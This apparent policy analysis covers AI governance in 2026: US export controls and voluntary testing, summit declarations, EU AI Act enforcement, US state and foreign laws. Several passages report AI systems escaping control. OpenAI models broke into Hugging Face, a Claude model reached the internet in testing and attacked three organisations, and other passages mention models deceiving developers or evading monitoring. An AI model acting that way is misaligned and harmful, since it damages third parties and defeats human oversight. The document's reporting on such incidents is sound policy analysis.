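In June, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that the department lifted the controls on both models about three weeks later, and that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6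 to vetted partners.

CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the restriction, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had more influence. The government can still stop a release, but it has no public standard for deciding when.

### Whether voluntary testing replaces reporting

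| | Reporting duty under Biden's order | CAISI agreements | 2026 testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer above the computing threshold | Five developers that agreed | Developers that choose to |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Hacking |
| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures and test results | The model, often with weaker safeguards | The model, for up to 30 days |
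| Penalty for refusing | Possible, because the duty was legally binding | None | None |

When a developer cooperates by giving government evaluators access to a model, the federal government probably learns more about the finished product in 2026 than it would have from the reports Biden required. A developer could have met that reporting duty by submitting the results of poor tests, but evaluators with access can run their own.

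The government may learn about a model much later under the 2026 framework than it would have under Biden's order. Suppose a developer starts training in January, plans to give trusted partners access on 1 August and releases the model to the public in September. Biden's order would have required the developer to report its plans in January. Under the 2026 framework, the 30 days before partner access begin on 2 July. Officials could ask for earlier access under a CAISI agreement, but the developer could refuse. An early report gives the government time to prepare defences or write a suitable test, which may take longer than a month.

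Voluntary testing also misses companies that don't want to take part, and those may be the ones that most need checking. Meta, for instance, was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May 2026. Officials can't compare a full set of models if some developers stay out.

Voluntary testing is therefore useful alongside a reporting duty but a poor replacement for one. Congress could combine the two by requiring developers to report large training runs and serious incidents, while CAISI tests the models that look most dangerous. Companies would still decide when to release their products, so this would not be a licensing system. For now, the binding duties on frontier developers come from states such as California and New York. If Congress blocked those laws without passing the audit requirements in the Great American AI Act, federal officials would depend on companies cooperating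 voluntarily.

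## Whether the AI summits gave up safety

The international AI summits have always relied on voluntary cooperation, as American testing does now. Governments have met four times, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The joint text they agreed at Bletchley was mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, but the one from New Delhi didn't mention them. Much of the technical work that began at the first two summits has continued, with less attention from heads of government.

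### Bletchley and Seoul

The governments at Bletchley addressed bias, privacy and the UN's development goals in their declaration, but focused on frontier AI. They worried that people could deliberately misuse a model or that a model could act against human intentions, and were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration gives developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. It sets no common rules and leaves each country to write its own risk-based policies. The signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach.

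The Seoul summit produced more text and more detail. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The declaration is short and doesn't mention catastrophic harm. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU addressed severe risks in a statement reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It describes models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission.

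The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe and wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, attended the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for the most severe threats and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. This is the strongest company promise from any of the four summits because it describes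 a situation in which a company has to stop, though each company chooses its own thresholds.

### Paris and New Delhi

Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries, including China, France and Australia, signed the Paris statement on 11 February 2025. Its main themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The signatories still wanted AI to be safe, and praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul. But they did not describe any catastrophic risk, and adopted none of the thresholds that ministers had planned nine months earlier. This is the clearest case of a summit dropping safety work, because the ministers had set Paris as the deadline for the thresholds.

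The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement, for different reasons. Vance used his Paris speech to warn against heavy regulation. Britain's objection was partly that the text was too weak. Its government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, called chakras, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. Only the "Secure and Trusted AI" theme comes close to the subject of Bletchley. Under it, governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They don't mention weapons, loss of control or frontier models. Most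 of the specific items are voluntary projects that governments "take note of", such as a collection of AI uses that other countries could copy. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, compared with none in the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul leaders' declaration.

Companies made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, so that governments can better understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing across languages and cultures. The language tests could help safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. But the companies did not commit to setting risk thresholds or holding back a dangerous model.

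| Summit | Main aims of the joint text | Severe risk | Company commitments | Governments and organisations behind the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Understand the risks of frontier AI and build policies to deal with them | Possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Ten companies agree with governments that new models need testing | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Ministers describe help with weapons and evasion of human oversight, and plan thresholds | 16 companies promise to set thresholds and hold back models whose risks they can't reduce enough | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
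| Paris, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No catastrophic risk described | Safety frameworks promised in Seoul fall due | 58 countries, without the US and UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Access, skills, growth and social benefit | Not mentioned | Companies agree to share data on use and test in more languages | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund |

### A count of the words

A word count shows how far the language changed. It covers the three declarations that both the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed, which excludes Paris. For Seoul, it uses the leaders' declaration without its annex. It includes every word that starts with "safe", "risk", "innovat" or "develop", and compounds such as "pro-innovation". Headings within the text are counted, but titles and lists of signatories are not. Each cell gives the rate per 1,000 words, then the number of uses.

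| | Bletchley (1,135 words) | Seoul (682 words) | New Delhi (916 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" and relatives | 13.2 (15) | 19.1 (13) | 0 (0) |
| "Risk" and relatives | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 0 (0) |
| "Innovation" and relatives | 1.8 (2) | 7.3 (5) | 5.5 (5) |
| "Development" and relatives | 8.8 (10) | 14.7 (10) | 15.3 (14) |

The important result is that the New Delhi text uses neither "safe" nor "risk" in more than 900 words. Words about innovation did not become more common in their place. They are slightly rarer than in the Seoul text, but in texts this short, one extra use changes a rate by about one point, so the small differences between the two are not meaningful.

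Counting words can't show what people meant by them. "Development" can mean building a model, training workers or making a poor country richer, and the New Delhi text uses it in all these ways. The leaders at Seoul used "safe" and related words more often than the governments at Bletchley did, but several of those uses are in names such as "AI Safety Summit", and the Seoul leaders said much less about what could go wrong. The count also misses synonyms such as "secure" and "security", which together appear four times in the New Delhi text. Nor can it show whether governments acted on the warnings they signed.

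The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February 2026, is nearly identical to the final text and already lacks the two words, so leaders did not cut them in last-minute bargaining. It was a revised draft, so an earlier version may have included them. India's programme for the summit had called one theme "Safe and Trusted AI", which suggests that somebody replaced "safe" with "secure" while governments were preparing the declaration.

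### How many governments endorsed the New Delhi text

News reports differ on whether there were 88, 89 or 91 endorsers, mostly because more countries joined after the summit. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), India first announced 88 on 21 February: 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91.

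Sources use the figure 89 for two different counts. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) counted 89 countries and organisations on 23 February, probably after one of the three latecomers had joined. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) counted 89 countries plus the EU, which matches the total of 91 without the UN fund. One more country has since joined, and the ministry now lists 92 endorsers.

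Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye are on the ministry's list. Most of the governments that warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 therefore endorsed a text without the word "risk" in 2026. They didn't necessarily change their minds, because endorsing the New Delhi text didn't require them to give anything up.

### The work that continued

The summits led to scientific reports as well as declarations. Before Bletchley, no group of governments had jointly commissioned a scientific review of the dangers of advanced AI. After the summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, would lead one. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before New Delhi.

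The report is still timed to the summits, although their declarations have moved away from its subject. It summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments with different policies to support the report, but also to ignore it.

The leaders in Seoul supported cooperation between their safety institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members compare methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes their work fairly accurately but no longer mentions safety, the purpose of that work.

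The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower task is a loss for people worried about discrimination, but it affected the work on catastrophic risk much less.

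The institute's leaders showed this in a letter to the prime minister on 29 November 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports their warning that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model reliably does what its developers want. They also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. Governments raised the same loss-of-control problem at Bletchley, but less bluntly. The institute can also still publish its findings, unlike CAISI in the United States.

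### The companies' promises from Seoul

The UK government updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025 to add companies that had joined the Seoul commitments. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the total reached 20, and each company was supposed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. During 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies that had published such a policy, all of which had made the Seoul commitments. By that count, eight of the 20 had not published one.

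It is easier to check whether a developer has published a safety policy than whether it has kept to it. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its tests are inconclusive. The developer could add safeguards and release the model, which the commitments allow if the safeguards are good enough. It could also rewrite its threshold so that the model falls below it. An outsider who sees only the final policy may be unable to tell whether the developer sensibly corrected the threshold or broke its promise.

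Governments could have helped by asking companies to report on what they had done. In Paris they only noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, and in New Delhi they didn't mention them. The commitments still have some value, because journalists, employees and lawmakers can quote them back to a company. But nobody has a duty to check whether companies keep them, and a company that never published a framework faces no penalty.

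### Two readings of "impact"

People who worry about advanced AI can read the word "impact" in the New Delhi summit's title as a way of pushing catastrophic risk aside. The missing thresholds and the word count support that reading, and so does the fact that AI models were much more capable in February 2026 than when governments met at Bletchley.

India presented its aim as "AI for All", meaning accessible and affordable technology and more global cooperation, according to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026). For a country with few data centres, software that doesn't work in the local language or a health service that can't afford AI may be a more immediate problem than a model that escapes human control. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many people hoped the summit would help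 middle powers, so that a handful of American and Chinese companies would not take most of the benefits. Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi text, compared with three that signed at Bletchley.

This explains why the organisers added access and development but not why they had to drop catastrophic risk. At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophe and supported help for developing countries in the same text. The ministers' statement at Seoul also covered both, and India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda backed it. These countries also have good reason to care about severe risks. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, a country with few hospitals would probably suffer more than a rich one.

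The number and variety of endorsers may better explain the weak text. They include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and a text that all of them accept is unlikely to commit them to much. But the United States and China had also both signed at Bletchley, so great-power rivalry alone can't explain it either. The biggest change since then was in the US government. The Trump administration refused to sign in Paris, where the text still called for safe AI, and endorsed the New Delhi text, which didn't. India may have dropped the word "safe" to win American support, but no public document proves this.

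### Geneva, Manchester and the signs of a return

If governments were only redirecting their safety work, it should have continued in other international bodies, but the evidence for this is mixed. G7 ministers meeting in Paris in 2026 discussed cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, according to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online*, though they spent much of the meeting on online safety. But on 2 September 2026, members of the G20, a group of large economies, unanimously endorsed the US-proposed "Carolina Principles". The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes them as a non-binding call for rules sector by sector, without new regulatory bodies for AI.

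Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of its plans, with a budget of nearly 6 million Swiss francs (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). The minister Albert Rösti wants all countries, including developing ones, to take part in AI, and closer links between rules, science and practical uses. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he also warned, on behalf of about 40 countries, about arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. Of these serious dangers to people's rights, only disinformation was among the dangers that dominated at Bletchley.

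The British government has made the more ambitious proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host the group's leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

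Burnham gave more detail to a committee of senior members of Parliament on 30 November 2026. One of them, Liam Byrne, asked him about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham replied by reading out part of the AI Security Institute's letter, according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham wants governments to agree that people must always keep control over AI systems, a principle also set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)).

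The proposal lacks a firm basis in domestic policy. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

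A common standard makes sense for models that companies build in a few countries and sell everywhere. But the G20 includes the United States, whose president has said he will resist such limits, so waiting for agreement could delay British law for as long as the US objects. Britain could also persuade other countries more easily if it already required at home what it wants from them. Its endorsement of the Carolina Principles in September is less of an obstacle to a British law, because existing bodies could collect incident reports and carry out safety checks.

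Governments in Geneva could show a return to safety by publishing the severe-risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul, or by asking an independent body to report on which companies had kept their promises. Putting "safety" back into a summit's title would be poor evidence of such a return. In Manchester, the most important details will be which incidents companies must report, to whom, and how quickly. The compact would go further than anything from the first four summits if the United States and China both accepted independent checks on their own companies' models. If it said only that humans must stay in control, it would add little to what ministers wrote in 2024.

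## Whether rules tightened elsewhere: advanced models, US states and other countries

A plan for a global agreement in 2027 puts no duties on companies in 2026. But in the EU, California and South Korea, developers of the most advanced models must now obey binding rules that did not apply to them in 2024, as would be expected if governments had redirected their AI rules instead of cutting them. Outside South Korea, there is much less sign of new duties for hiring and credit software of the kind covered by the EU's postponed rules.

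### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from keeping technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. According to a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, most developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and developers must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

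Developers of models with systemic risk must also address large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list is wider than the one CAISI uses in the United States.

The AI Office can put pressure on a developer in three steps, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as an escalating sequence:

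1. It demands documents and other information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its purpose and legal basis and set a deadline.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or if independent scientists warn of a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself. It can bring in outside experts and ask for the source code.
3. It tells the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

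The Act calls all of these "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A developer can also end a dispute by offering to reduce the risk, and the Commission can then make that offer legally binding.

Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval. Even if a developer doesn't report its own breach, its employees can report it to the Office through a confidential channel, and so can businesses that build products on its model. A panel of 60 independent experts can also issue a formal alert by majority vote, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

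### The first four months of enforcement

The Office used the first of these powers three weeks after enforcement began. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. In May, Christoph had suggested that a broad first round would show whether the Office meant to supervise developers routinely or only react to scandals.

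In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic also said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. After these disclosures, on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Brussels had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

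In October Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, revealed that the Office had sent requests to both companies. It had first reviewed documents they disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report. An American official in the same position could not have compelled the companies to provide more. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

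The next step would be a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing separate investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

In four months, the EU has asked a lot of questions but has not announced a fine or ordered a model off the market. That is a normal pace for the EU. The main duties under the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, that December. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine within a year.

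Staffing may limit the AI Office's enforcement. Agence Europe reported, before the enforcement powers began, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Some of them now have to read the answers of more than 30 companies while others prepare two investigations of well-funded developers. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. In an open letter described by Uuk, three groups including Pour Demain complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

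### Whether the AI Act covers accidents in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence, because both incidents happened during tests and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story, raised the question of whether the Act covered the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed this. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

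The Commission's case is stronger if the company already sold the same model in the EU when the incident happened, or released it soon afterwards without addressing the problem. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk clearly applies to a model on the market, and an escape during testing is evidence about that risk. The case is weak if the company uses the model only internally. If the lawyers are right, the EU has no direct authority over a developer while it is running its most capable models with the fewest safeguards, even though an escape may harm European companies.

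A court could settle this, but only after an investigation, a decision and an appeal. The Commission could avoid some of the difficulty by focusing on how the developers answered its requests, because giving it misleading information is itself a breach.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 goes further in regulating how developers use their own models internally. It requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design.

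| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same in substance |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours |
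| Who receives the reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The most important document is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it will respond to that risk and how it protects the model's weights from theft. In California, a catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The causes covered include weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer chooses its own thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments, but breaking its own framework is now illegal, and the state's attorney general can sue.

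SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger. Developers below the revenue limit have lighter duties, mainly to publish basic information about each new frontier model.

SB 53 defines a serious incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anybody may not qualify. California could therefore be clearly entitled to learn about a developer's internal risks without automatically getting a report on a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

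The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, while the EU's limit would be 3 percent. Developers have more to fear from bad publicity and from claims for damages, in which lawyers could use a broken promise as evidence.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if lawmakers brought it closer to California's law. Both states now regulate frontier developers more than they did in 2024, but both governors rejected stronger rules.

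Illinois's 2026 law borrows from the other two and adds an independent auditor, who reviews whether a developer is complying with its own safety policies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). If a developer's policy is to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, the auditor can find out whether the tests took place. But if the policy sets the threshold for danger too high, the developer can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. The audit still makes it much harder for developers to publish a good policy and ignore it, whereas nobody checks compliance under the Seoul commitments.

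The bill passed the Illinois legislature almost unanimously, and state lawmakers across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. ABC News reports that lawmakers had retreated from broader laws, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, and turned to narrower problems such as how chatbots talk to children. Colorado's retreat fits this pattern. States have therefore tightened their rules on catastrophic risks and chatbots while often giving up on rules against discrimination, and Congress could still override much of what they have passed.

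### Britain's missing law

Britain has no equivalent of these state laws, although its government once planned one. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The government repeatedly delayed the bill and never introduced it.

The current AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says he won't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He told an audience at the Labour Party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the data centres and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a large language model. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer can train on material it owns or licenses, and one that copies without permission is more likely to face a civil claim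 than a prosecution.

Copyright is also a poor safety rule because it applies only to training in Britain, and most of the models that British people use come from abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it had to drop its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in the UK. Copyright law also applies regardless of how dangerous a model is, so a developer could license all its training data and still train a model that designs pathogens.

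In mid-October the government instead tabled a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as energy. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. A developer would be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or a data centre relied on its model.

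Smith, who opposes the clause, objects that ministers introduced it at the last main stage for amendments and left Parliament about a day to examine it. This objection is serious because the power is so broad. The clause is still closer to a binding testing regime than anything else the British government has proposed since Kyle's bill. But it would give ministers discretion, and developers could not tell from the text which tests to run before a release.

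Pressure for a clearer duty grew in November. On the 18th, a House of Commons committee called for a regulator with the power to stop a model's release. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, wanted testing before release to become the norm. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law. He warned that legislating could mean Britain had "lost access to the frontier models". *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

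Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the October clause, under which ministers could require a developer to test. He could say that a reserve power for emergencies worries companies less than a duty covering every release. If so, the government accepts that the law may sometimes require tests, but disagrees with the committee about how often it should and who should decide.

### Whether a law would cost Britain access

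Byrne is right about the law, but the power to set terms is no use if companies would rather leave than accept them. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and has no leading developer of general-purpose models. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) describes Reynolds as worried about unilateral restrictions. That is a fair worry, because a developer might accept a British rule that several other countries shared but leave over one that only Britain had.

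The best available figures suggest that a British law would have a modest effect on access to models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. If a British law held up as many releases as all of the EU's rules, Britain would lose prompt access to about four more of every 100 models released in America.

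That estimate treats every release alike, although a month without the best model for finding software flaws could matter more than missing a dozen minor releases. It also doesn't account for the EU being a larger market, where companies may tolerate rules they would not accept in Britain. On the other hand, privacy and competition law probably explain some of the European delays, so the AI Act's share may be below four in 100. The British figure is also awkward for Reynolds, because Britain reached 7 percent with no AI law.

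The effect of a British law would depend on what it required. Suppose Parliament required developers to send Britain the safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports that they already prepare for California. This would cost a large developer close to nothing extra, and it is hard to believe that one would abandon British customers over it. But if a regulator could block releases, Britain would lose access to a model, at least for a while, each time the regulator used that power. Blocking a model would also protect the country less than it seems to, because a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital, while the hospital's own security staff would have to work without it.

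Unlike British businesses, AISI needs access to a model before it goes on sale, while the developer can still fix what the testers find. Developers provide this early access voluntarily, and Constantin reports that officials fear a new regulator could put it at risk. Companies might become more guarded if a finding could lead to a ban. But they also have a reason to cooperate, because AISI finds weaknesses they have missed. A law could also make early access compulsory for any model sold in Britain.

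Washington may have more influence than Parliament over British access to advanced models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes press reports in October that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision. Britain had passed no AI law that could have provoked the block. The episode supports Reynolds by showing that access can disappear, but it also shows that leaving developers unregulated does not guarantee access.

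His claim that no single country could pass such a law is too strong. South Korea has a national law with safety duties for very large models. China makes companies assess the security of many public chatbots and register them before launch. Neither country requires exactly what the Commons committee wants, and China can rely on its own developers if foreign ones stay away. The access argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about a British veto on releases, but not to refuse a law on reporting.

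### Canada, South Korea, Japan, India and China

Canada came close to a general AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy, would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with heavy fines for violations. It lapsed in January 2025 when the session of Parliament ended. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation. The government's attitude changed, but companies lost no duties because the bill had never become law. Canada has been more ambitious abroad, where it has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

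South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, unlike the American state laws, covers both advanced models and everyday decisions. Companies that provide high-impact AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage its risks, be able to explain its results and keep a person in charge of it. They must also tell users when a service uses generative AI, and label deepfakes. Developers of systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life.

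Korea's sanctions are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, or one fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before late January 2027. But the duties already apply. A Korean lender has been legally required to manage the risks of its software since January 2026, whereas the EU has postponed the AI Act's equivalent duty for banks until December 2027. Korea is still the clearest counterexample to the idea that governments everywhere are giving up on rules for high-risk uses.

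Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, has no penalties. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give advice and guidance. Companies have reasons to follow that advice, such as protecting their reputation and their chances of winning public contracts, and laws on privacy, copyright and fraud still apply. But the advice is not enforceable, and Japan already relied on voluntary guidelines before the Act.

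India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They recommend relying on existing law and voluntary measures, and say a separate AI law is not needed at this stage. The government had briefly taken a stricter approach in March 2024, when the technology ministry told large platforms to get permission before offering undertested models to the public. It dropped the demand two weeks later after start-ups and investors protested.

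India has been much firmer about synthetic media. Since 20 February 2026, it has required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove illegal material within three hours of an official or court order, down from 36. These rules took effect in the week of the New Delhi summit, where the government left the word "risk" out of the declaration. Critics worry that the three-hour limit will lead platforms to delete lawful posts to be safe, which would restrict free speech.

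China had binding rules on generative AI before the loosening began. Since August 2023, services that could influence public opinion have needed a security assessment and official registration. In September 2025 China also began requiring labels on AI-generated content, both visible and in the file's metadata. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

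That announcement is a plan, and China has discussed a general AI law since at least 2023 without passing one. Some of its existing rules also serve censorship, such as the security assessment that checks whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable. Even so, China's record of adding rules weakens the common argument for deregulation that every new requirement at home puts American and European companies further behind China.

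### The direction of change since 2024

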